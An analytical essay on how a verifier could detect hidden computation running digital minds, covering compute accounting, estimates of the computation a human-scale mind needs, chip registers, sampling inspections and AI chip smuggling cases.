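It is debatable whether the verifier should treat those 36,000 processor-days as a possible hiding place. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well the two are matched. One of their methods assumes that the declared program ran about as efficiently as such a program can:

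*processor time accounted for* = *declared operations* ÷ (*peak rate* × *best achievable utilisation*)

If the verifier thinks that 50 per cent is achievable, which Baker and colleagues say is already common in AI training, the declared work accounts for 24,000 ÷ 0.5 = 48,000 processor-days and the remainder falls to 22,000. The remainder would fall to 10,000 if the verifier knew that the program could not run at more than 40 per cent. Baker and colleagues want the verifier to estimate high, so that a Prover cannot gain hidden time by running its programs more efficiently than the verifier believed possible. Honest operators with slower programs may then be unable to account for all their time, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could give them technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

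*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) makes no such allowance. It assumes that the operator is trying to cheat and controls how fast everything runs, so the declared work might have run at the published peak rate and left all the other time free. On that assumption the remainder stays at 46,000. This figure is safer but probably far too high for most real programs.

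The peak rate also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the processor uses for each number. Kimpson and colleagues give the published peaks for Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, as 19.5 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion for 16-bit and 624 trillion for 8-bit whole numbers. An operator could declare 16-bit work that fills half the available time and secretly run 8-bit work in the other half, doing as many hidden operations as the chip could have done in the full time at 16 bits. A verifier should therefore keep the work account in processor time and convert the remainder into operations only at the end, using the fastest format that hidden work could use. The example site's peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second applies to the declared format. If an 8-bit format doubled that rate, the remainder of 46,000 processor-days could hold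 as many operations as 92,000 processor-days of declared work.

Each account covers different hiding places:

| Account | Machines the verifier does not know about | Undeclared programs on declared processors | Computation inside a declared program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Yes, if the processors were once in the books | No | No |
| Energy | Yes, if they are inside the measured boundary | Only if processors declared idle are drawing power | No |
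| Work | No | Yes, it limits their total size | No |

The last column matters for AI agreements as well as for digital minds. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors that would record what AI chips do, lists a similar open problem, which is that somebody might smuggle extra computation into a verified workload, for example through inputs presented as training data.

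### Two meanings of "compute accounting"

AI researchers call computing power "compute", and they use "compute accounting" for two procedures. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for an estimate of how much computation one customer has used on a cluster of rented machines. The company that owns the machines makes the estimate so that a regulator can tell whether the customer has passed a reporting threshold.

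The company can start from its billing records. It can multiply the computing power of the rented processors by the length of the rental to get the customer's "compute budget", an upper limit on the size of any single workload. The company can refine this with measurements such as readings from counters inside the chips, memory traffic or electricity use. Heim and colleagues recommend estimating the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer could train a model in stages with several companies and stay below the threshold at each.

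*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still uses this meaning. For each job, it multiplies the peak rate by the utilisation, the active seconds and the number of chips. It then adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours on the bill.

The procedure works only if the company that rents out the machines is willing to report on its customers. A community that owns its computers has no such company and receives no bill. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that billing data do not cover computers on organisations' own premises. He also found that rules in the European Union, the United States (since revoked) and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures for the computation they used, with no independent technical way to check them.

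Baker and colleagues use "compute accounting" to mean comparing a site's estimated total computation with its declared uses. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar procedure, in which a data centre records what its chips did, the verifier confirms the records, and the data centre then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The work account above follows this second meaning, because an estimate of use can be balanced only against an independent total.

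### Why count chips?

Baker and colleagues considered several other resources that a verifier might account for. They looked for one that takes up a lot of physical space and has few uses outside large-scale AI, so that inspectors would not have to pry into unrelated activities. High-end AI chips do well on both criteria. Algorithms are fairly specialised but take up very little space. Training data also take up very little space, and people use them for smaller AI projects too. Skilled staff do not spend all their time on AI, and many other people could learn the same skills.

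Electricity use can help reveal large AI data centres, which use unusually large amounts of power for their size and often have their own substations or stand next to a power plant. But an operator could spread its chips over many sites, and it may be hard to trace a power plant's output to every user. Water use is an even less reliable indicator. Evaporative cooling uses about 1,800 to 2,900 litres per megawatt-hour, so the example site might use 180,000 to 290,000 litres an hour at its full 100 MW. If it used mechanical chillers instead, it would need more electricity but no water for cooling.

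These arguments assume that the forbidden activity needs thousands of specialised chips, but a digital mind may not. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors, which anyone can buy, have the same computing power as 33 AI chips of the same period. If a mind could run on a few dozen AI chips, the processor account would have to include gaming machines, and counting chips would become much more intrusive. Gaming machines also use electricity, so an energy account could include machines that a register of AI chips would miss, provided that they were inside the measured boundary and drew enough power to be distinguished from measurement error.

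## How little undeclared computation would break a welfare floor?

Nuclear inspectors design their checks to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. A verifier of a welfare floor needs a similar figure for computation. If the floor protects every mind, the natural choice is the amount needed to run one mind. For a human-scale mind running in real time, we can call this amount a mind-equivalent. Nobody has run such a mind on a computer, so we have to rely on estimates based on the human brain, which range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup> operations per second.

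### What one human-scale mind might cost

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to find a usable number. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, and his main method follows the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, which signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. These pass between neurons through junctions called synapses, of which there are 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. Carlsmith assumes each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. Several older estimates assumed about 100, but the brain does not seem to have enough energy for that.

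In the simplest model, each spike costs one operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations to cover complications such as learning and the way a synapse's effect changes over some milliseconds. The product is

(10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 operations) = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second.

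Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second are enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> are needed at under 10 per cent. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated the computation needed to do the work of the retina and scaled it up to 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Anders Sandberg divided the brain's power use, roughly 20 watts, by the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, which gave a ceiling of about 10<sup>22</sup> information-erasing operations per second. Carlsmith doubts that the true requirement is above such a ceiling, though he does not consider the argument airtight.

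Much higher figures come from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for scanning a particular brain and running a copy of it as software. They multiplied the number of things the program must track by the operations each one needs per update and by the updates per second:

| What the program tracks | Number | Operations per update | Updates per second | Operations per second |
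|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between groups of neurons | 10<sup>13</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>2</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Connections between single neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10 | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Electrical state of small sections of each neuron | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Amounts of chemicals in each section | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
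| Single molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> |

The second row multiplies out to 10<sup>19</sup>. Carlsmith noticed that the roadmap's figure of 10<sup>18</sup> seems inconsistent with its own method. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between the second row and the fourth. Carlsmith cautions that attendees of a brain emulation workshop are unlikely to be a representative sample.

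Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count operations. Carlsmith counts an operation only when a spike arrives, which happens at most once a second at an average synapse, whereas the roadmap's model of single neurons updates every connection 1,000 times a second. That alone accounts for a factor of a thousand or more. The rest arises because Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimate what is needed to reproduce the brain's inner workings.

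A verifier who wants to rule out hidden minds has to know how little computation might be enough, whereas both studies estimate an amount that would be enough. Carlsmith compares his project to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are sufficient to cross the river, but somebody may be able to build a bridge with fewer. He also explicitly leaves out consciousness and moral status, so a program that matched human performance at 10<sup>15</sup> might have no welfare at all. If welfare depends on copying the brain's inner workings closely, the roadmap's higher rows are the better guide.

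Later work has not settled the matter. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10<sup>16</sup> as a convenient unit, without claiming that this much computing would reproduce a human mind. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> and raises it to about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> on the ground that brains are more efficient than computers. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range of 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which is higher largely because it uses the fastest rate at which a neuron could fire, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, instead of the average. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers still do not know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Each row of the roadmap's table assumes a different level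 of detail.

### Smaller and stranger minds

All these figures are for a human brain, but a welfare floor might also cover simpler minds. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a cat's brain has 3 per cent as many synapses as a human brain, and a mouse's 0.1 per cent. If the computation needed is proportional to the number of synapses and a human mind takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a mouse mind takes 10<sup>12</sup>. The neuromorphic study gives a lower figure for the mouse, about four orders of magnitude below the human one. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can already simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, though nobody has shown that such a simulation feels anything.

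A mind that was not copied from a brain might need even less computation, or might not divide neatly into individuals. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, describes one AI model on one cluster of processors that talks to people as a hundred different virtual friends. An inspector could count one mind or a hundred. Shiller also warns that the importance of digital minds' welfare may not be proportional to their number or the work they do. A mind-equivalent therefore measures only computation. Two programs that use the same amount of computation could differ greatly in how much they can suffer, and one might not suffer at all.

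### Minds per processor

Each processor at the example site performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is Carlsmith's central figure for one mind, so the site's 100,000 processors could run 100,000 mind-equivalents. The total would be 10 million if a mind needs 10<sup>13</sup>, the bottom of his range, or 100 if it needs 10<sup>18</sup>, which Shiller uses in a worked example. The fourth column applies each figure to the 46,000 processor-days that the strictest version of the work account left unexplained.

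| Operations per second for one mind | Processors per mind | Minds on the whole site | Minds in the remainder | Processor power per mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.01 | 10 million | 4.6 million | 7 watts |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 100,000 | 46,000 | 700 watts |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,000 | 100 | 46 | 700,000 watts |

The roadmap's figure for modelling the electrical state of each neuron is 10<sup>22</sup>. By that estimate, one mind would need ten million processors to run in real time, so the community would have to own a hundred such sites.

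Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough for the signals at synapses. If the site's processors are twice as fast in that format, the remainder could run 92,000 minds at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each.

A hidden copy of a brain might take up far more equipment than its operations suggest, because it could need so much memory. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the coarsest model for which they give a processing figure would need 50 terabytes of memory, and that the model of single neurons would need 8,000. If each processor at the site had 100 gigabytes of fast memory, 50 terabytes would fill 500 processors, even though the mind used only one processor's worth of operations. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the links between processors are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains, ahead of raw processing power. The verifier should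 not count on a large memory requirement, though, because a mind built in some other way need not store every synapse.

Over the long run, power is an unreliable measure of how many minds a site could run, because processors may become more efficient. In the example, one mind-equivalent on today's hardware draws 700 watts, although 20 watts is enough for a brain. If processors became as efficient as a brain, a 700-watt gap in the energy account could hide 35 minds instead of one, and the site's 100 megawatts could run five million.

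### Fast minds and slow ones

A digital mind need not run at the speed of a human one. Suppose a community runs one a thousand times faster. In a calendar day the mind lives through 1,000 days, or nearly three years. It uses a thousand times as many operations per second, so at 10<sup>15</sup> it occupies 1,000 processors, but each second of its experience still costs the same. It follows that

*subjective time* = *operations* ÷ *operations per subjective second*.

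A limit on undeclared operations is therefore a limit on undeclared experience, however fast the minds run. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each mind, the 46,000 processor-days amount to about 126 years of experience. That could be 46,000 minds running for one day each, or 46 minds running a thousand times faster, each experiencing nearly three years in one day. How much a mind could be sped up is uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom found that simulations of neurons can run faster only until communication between processors becomes the bottleneck.

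The nuclear timetable would be useless for minds running at high speeds. The IAEA allows a month for detecting a sudden diversion of separated plutonium, and a mind running at a thousand times human speed would live through 82 years in that time. Whatever the mind's speed, a verifier who discovers mistreatment can only stop it from continuing, because it starts when the program does. Inspectors who notice a theft of plutonium in time can still prevent the harm, because the thief has yet to turn the plutonium into a weapon.

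A mind run slowly is harder to detect because it uses less hardware and power. If a mind needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at normal speed, running it at a tenth of that speed takes a tenth of one processor, or 70 watts, and it experiences one year every ten calendar years. Daily readings of a 100-megawatt site are unlikely to show it. Adding up the readings over ten years doesn't help much, because the meter's systematic error accumulates as fast as the energy used by the hidden computation.

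Slowness also limits the harm. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, about the size of a human brain, on 27 ordinary processors. Each simulated second took 50 days. His program could not store the connections, so it regenerated them whenever it needed them, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought this made it ill suited to emulating a real brain. Even if a mind could run that way, one hour of its experience would take almost 500 years. A verifier should worry instead about slow minds that run for years at perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of normal speed, on equipment whose absence nobody would notice.

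### How much finer than an AI agreement?

Baker and colleagues set the scope of their scheme at thousands of chips for several months so that states could oversee frontier AI without intruding on smaller activities. Taking 3,000 chips as an example of "thousands", the three goals compare as follows:

| Goal | Amount to detect | Share of the example plant or site | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
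| Stolen plutonium | 8 kg | 0.1% of a year's throughput | One month |
| Large-scale AI work | 3,000 chips | 3% of the processors | Several months |
| One mind at 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 processor | 0.001% of the processors | None without harm |

On Carlsmith's central figure, a floor that protects every mind needs a bound thousands of times tighter than an AI agreement does. If the verifier could measure the site's total work with a standard error of 1 per cent, as at the plutonium plant, that error would equal 1,000 processors. The smallest excess the verifier could reliably detect, at 3.29 standard errors, would be 3,290 mind-equivalents. To detect a single mind with the same confidence, the verifier would need a standard error of about 0.0003 per cent, a hundredth of what the plutonium plant would need to detect the loss of 8 kg.

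If a mind requires 10<sup>18</sup>, however, a measurement with the same 1 per cent error would reliably reveal four minds, and an error of 0.3 per cent would be enough to reveal one. A scheme built for AI agreements would then come close to serving a welfare floor as well, whereas at 10<sup>13</sup> it would miss hundreds of thousands of minds. Knowing which figure is right could matter more than almost any improvement in metering, but metering engineers can't determine it.

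### Should there be a threshold?

A verifier could respond by setting a threshold, say 1,000 processors, and promising to detect only larger violations. The best reason to do so is that it limits the scale of the harm. A community that owned the example site could mistreat 100,000 minds there at 10<sup>15</sup> each if there were no accounting, but a reliable threshold would prevent it from hiding more than 1,000 for long.

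A threshold would matter most to people who want many minds. Shiller expects that large populations of digital minds, if they come about, would consist mainly of replacements for office workers and inhabitants of simulated worlds. Somebody who wanted to exploit digital workers for profit would have a reason to run thousands, so a limit of 1,000 would be a serious obstacle. The risk of detection also provides some deterrence below the threshold. If one sigma is 1,000 processors, a community that hides 1,000 minds has a 26 per cent chance of setting off the alarm in any one test, and it faces that risk again whenever the measurement errors change.

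The burden on honest communities is another reason for a threshold. A verifier trying to find every mind at 10<sup>15</sup> would have to track individual processors. Baker and colleagues treat about three gaming processors as equivalent to one AI chip, so a few gaming machines in somebody's bedroom might be enough for a mind. Monitoring at that level would leave very little of the self-government that the communities were set up to protect.

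But a threshold fits minds less well than it fits plutonium. The 8 kg figure has a physical basis, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, whereas a single mind can suffer. The first mistreated mind is harmed as badly as the thousandth, and ruling out 10,000 others does not help it. Somebody who wants to torment a mind needs only one, and Shiller mentions that people might create simulated beings out of malevolence or a wish to "play god". The verifier would also hardly deter anyone from running one hidden mind, because with a sigma of 1,000 processors, doing so raises the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to 5.01 per cent.

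Small allowances also add up. If one processor can run one mind, a thousand communities that each stay just under a threshold of 1,000 processors could together run almost a million hidden minds. And a threshold fixed in processors would allow more hidden minds as software improved. If programmers reduced the computation a mind needs from 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second to 10<sup>13</sup>, 1,000 processors could run 100,000 minds instead of 1,000.

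These objections are strong against a threshold in the rule itself, which would permit the mistreatment of a limited number of minds, but weaker against a threshold in the physical accounts. The floor could protect every mind while the verifier stated openly that its meters could detect only violations above a certain size. Smaller violations would have to be found in other ways, and the other methods that Baker and colleagues propose may not be enough. They suggest whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, but say that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Somebody who hides a single mind on a single machine may have no accomplices.

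## Can every processor be found and counted?

If one processor can run a mind, the verifier needs a nearly exact register of processors. This may be possible, because inspectors can count processors exactly. But the register can still be wrong if someone never entered a processor in it, sold one and left a dummy in its place, or wrote one off as scrap while it still worked.

### From the factory to the shredder

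Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a "chip directory" so that governments could check one another's AI training. The directory would track chips from the factory onwards. Factories make chips in batches on thin discs of silicon called wafers, which other plants cut up before packaging each chip with its electrical connections. If a wafer or chip disappeared, whoever last held it would be responsible. Once a finished chip reached its owner, the directory would link its unique identity to that owner, who would have to report any later sale or breakage.

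Inspectors test the directory by picking listed chips at random and asking to see them. Makers often burn a serial number into the chip, which inspectors can read physically and electronically. An owner who does not want inspectors in the building can send the server that holds the chip to a neutral site.

The formula that nuclear inspectors use for containers also gives the number of chips to check. For the example site's 100,000 processors, with a 5 per cent chance of missing the problem:

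| Processors missing | Processors to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 40 | 7,216 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Sampling can reveal with little effort that 1,000 processors are missing, but if only one is missing, it saves a verifier almost no work over counting them all. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could monitor a world stock of ten million. That is slightly fewer inspectors than the IAEA had in 2021. However, these inspections would be meant to detect AI training runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is enough to give a mind 317 years of experience if each second of experience takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations.

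The verifier can sample sites in the same way. If a community spreads its processors over 200 sites and some are missing from ten of them, inspectors must count everything at 52 sites to have a 95 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten. They must also stop the owner from moving servers to each site before they arrive, either by counting at all the chosen sites on the same day or by watching for departures with security cameras, as Scher and Thiergart suggest.

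An inspector who reads only a server's label may mistake a substitute for the real machine. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, they allege that the defendants used substitute servers and moved identification labels to hide the diversion from auditors. No court has convicted the defendants.

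Making the chip prove its identity is safer. The inspector sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it. This fails if the owner extracts the key, because another machine can then answer in the chip's place. An alternative is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives an identity from tiny manufacturing variations, but Ansari reports that its security and feasibility need more research. Inspectors could also set a timed calculation that a cheap substitute would be too slow to finish.

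Scrapped processors need to be checked as carefully as purchased ones. The example site wrote off 3,000 processors during the year. If 1,000 of them still worked and were secretly taken elsewhere, the processor account would still balance, just as a plutonium account can balance if the operator overstates how much left with the waste. To prevent this, the owner could keep broken processors in a sealed store until an inspector has read each one's identity and watched it being shredded. Shavit proposes an investigation when one owner reports an unusually large loss. That may be enough for an AI agreement, but it would miss small false write-offs.

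### Checking the total from outside

All these checks start from entries in the register. To find processors that nobody entered, the verifier needs an independent figure for how many exist.

Advanced chips can be counted today because so few factories make them. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could produce chips at "14 nanometres" or below, an industry label for how fine the circuits are. Monitors could work at every one, with cameras on the key machines. A new factory would need lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns onto wafers, so the verifier could look for secret factories by tracking sales of those machines.

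Inside a factory, inspectors could reconstruct the output from what went in:

*finished processors* = *wafers* × *chips per wafer* × *yield* × *packaging yield*

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and packaging yield is the share of those that survive packaging. Suppose, with invented figures, that the example site's 100,000 processors came from 2,500 wafers with room for 60 chips each, or 150,000 chips in total. If 70 per cent work, 105,000 go on to packaging, and if packaging ruins 5,000, 100,000 are left. A community that declared only 90,000 would have to explain the other 10,000.

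The yield is the weak point because the factory reports it. If the true yield were 71 per cent, the factory could record about 1,400 finished processors as rejects and sell them off the books. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the tests that separate good chips from bad, then count and destroy the rejects. Even real rejects can be useful, since chipmakers often sell partly faulty chips with the faulty sections switched off.

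A factory usually has many customers, so the verifier checks totals. It adds up the processors that all the communities declare, those they have verifiably scrapped and those the factory still has in stock. If the sum is less than the factory's output, somebody has undeclared processors, but only the records of each transfer can show who.

Suppose the register for the example site is 1 per cent short. It then omits 1,000 processors, enough for 1,000 minds at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each. These processors raise the unexplained remainder from 46,000 processor-days to 47,000 if they are at the site, but don't change it if they are somewhere else.

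### How well does anyone track chips now?

The largest real test is the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which began in October 2022. Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips seem to have got through each year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip about as fast as one of the example site's processors. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

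Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the figure in two ways. The first took cases that prosecutors or journalists had made public, which involve nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each might sell, which gave about 700,000. This agreement is not very reassuring, because each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and the assumed range of 10 to 80 per cent is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

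Other estimates are as uncertain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the two estimates are not independent. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware converts that to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the model, but SemiAnalysis has not disclosed a count.

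Even the legal stock of processors is hard to count. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error that had inflated its world total by 5 per cent. The excess, about a million H100-equivalents, was ten times the number of processors at the example site.

Outsiders can also compare two countries' trade records, much as nuclear inspectors compare the sender's and receiver's records of the same shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. Much less has been found in records of individual shipments, where the American non-profit C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, according to Diario TI's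 *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*.

Checking the count against demand would be of little use for a welfare floor. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's stock from the workloads its AI industry needs to run. Its estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is close to the 2.7 million that a colleague had published a day earlier by counting supply, though the author admits to a lot of guesswork. Somebody who hides a mind will not report its workload, so the demand estimate would miss it too.

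Counting one company's chips has proved difficult enough. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out AI chips, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them from Nvidia by November 2025. Nvidia audited the company late that year at the American government's request and found about 86,000, as Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, recounts. If Megaspeed began with none and retired none, the processor account gives

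136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 missing processors.

American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. It has not said how many it found in the warehouses, and two of the eight data centre operators it claimed to have visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia had sold the chips, so it had an interest in what its checks found.

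Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told American senators in December 2026 that the company had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed resisted inspections (The News International, 2026, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*). But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Either the cut-off was incomplete or the chips came through other sellers. A manufacturer's sales records are therefore a poor substitute for a register that follows each chip.

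Serial numbers help trace a machine once somebody has found it. The Taiwanese company Gigabyte traced servers in a Shanghai data centre to shipments it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*. Gigabyte said it did not know how the servers got there.

### Asking a chip where it is

A verifier could check some chips' locations without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip proves the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Using several servers narrows the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several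 years, and considers the software version achievable in the near term.

This might show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in Shanghai, but it could not distinguish a declared computer hall from a basement across the street, the distinction that matters in a small community. If a registered chip stops responding, inspectors at least have a reason to visit, but they would not know to check a chip that was not on their list.

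Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach a Chip Security Act to the annual American defence bill. The bill had not yet passed. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. A few days before the agreement, however, Nvidia announced that foreign customers who rent out AI computing power would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits.

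### Why track chips instead of data centres?

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argue that a verifier should concentrate on chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide 5,000 of them in one place. Such a cluster needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and roughly 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW. Several hidden clusters might work together over a network. Hiding them also gets easier every year, because the computation that chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold annually. At that rate, the same work would take about a tenth of the power after five years.

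Scher and Thiergart add that searching for data centres would waste inspectors' time and cause unnecessary friction. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80 per cent of data centre power went to work other than AI, and some data centres housed classified government networks. Chips, however, come from a few factories. They still recommend monitoring data centre construction, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

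The argument about hiding is even stronger for a welfare floor, because a single processor uses less power than a kettle and nobody will find it by looking for an unusual building. The argument about wasted time is weaker, because a mind might run on ordinary processors that an AI inspector would be right to ignore.

MIRI researchers have since drafted a treaty on this basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have governments locate existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. That limit is strict for AI training, but if each mind needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, it would still let every owner run 16 minds unmonitored.

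A register of processors is worthless if somebody can build machines without the verifier's knowledge, so tracking chips replaces the search for secret data centres with a search for secret factories. At present the factories are easier to find, because an advanced factory is enormous and depends on equipment from very few suppliers. But tracking chips requires outside monitors in every factory, including those whose own government might want to help a local community cheat. That problem is mainly political, and better chips would not solve it.

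The advantage may not last either. Ansari warns that chip-making is becoming less concentrated. Security features built into chips might help, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

### A community that makes its own

If a community has its own chip factory, no outside seller has a record to compare with the community's declaration. The verifier must therefore treat the factory as a balance area, with wafers going in and processors, rejects and broken wafers coming out. Inspectors would also have to check the building against its drawings for exits they did not know about. In the factory example, each wafer yielded 40 finished processors, so a worker who walked out with one completed wafer could supply 40 minds at 10<sup>15</sup> if someone could cut and package the chips.

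The inputs to count would be lithography machines, blank wafers, the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and masks. A mask carries part of the circuit pattern, and each chip design needs its own set. Masks may be the most useful item to control, because inspectors could keep them under seal between production runs. Inspectors could also check the wafer account against a log of how many wafers each lithography machine had exposed.

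The community could also build slower chips with older equipment. Shavit drew the line at 14 nanometres because efficient AI training needs chips at least that advanced, but running a mind may not. If a crude home-made chip performed 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, a mind that needs 10<sup>15</sup> would take 1,000 chips, which would be conspicuous, but one that needs 10<sup>13</sup> would take only ten. To rule that out, the verifier would have to monitor the many older factories that make chips for cars and washing machines.

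### Chips sold before the register began

A register started today would have no verified count of the processors that already exist. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which governments might be unable to locate or refit with security features. In his account, these chips limit how small a violation his system can detect. The smallest detectable violation is much larger now, because Epoch AI's correction implies a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026.

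The verifier would have to reconstruct who owns the old chips from invoices, customs records and inspections, as the IAEA reconstructed South Africa's uranium production. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax breaks or other help for small owners who move their chips into large data centres. An amnesty would also make sense, because a community that faces punishment for declaring an old machine has a good reason to hide it.

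Old chips will gradually matter less to an AI agreement. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the new AI computing capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months, so the chips in use today will soon be a small share of the total. Their shrinking share doesn't protect the minds running on them, because an old processor can run as many minds in ten years as it does now, or more if the software improves. The welfare floor depends on how many unregistered processors still work, and that number falls only as they break or their owners declare them.

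### Ordinary, analogue and living computers

Shavit leaves personal computers out of his directory because monitoring them would mean surveilling private citizens, which he considers unethical. Any register has to define which processors it covers. American export rules define an advanced chip by its total performance, its performance relative to its size and whether the maker markets it for data centres, and the government has already had to revise this definition. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice anyone who pooled a very large number of gaming processors, though a few in a home could go unnoticed.

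A verifier can roughly estimate how much computation this exemption allows without inspecting any homes. If a community has 100,000 inhabitants who each own a computer capable of 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, their machines can together perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. That is enough to run 100 minds that each need 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or 10,000 minds that each need 10<sup>13</sup>, if the computers did nothing else and could work together efficiently.

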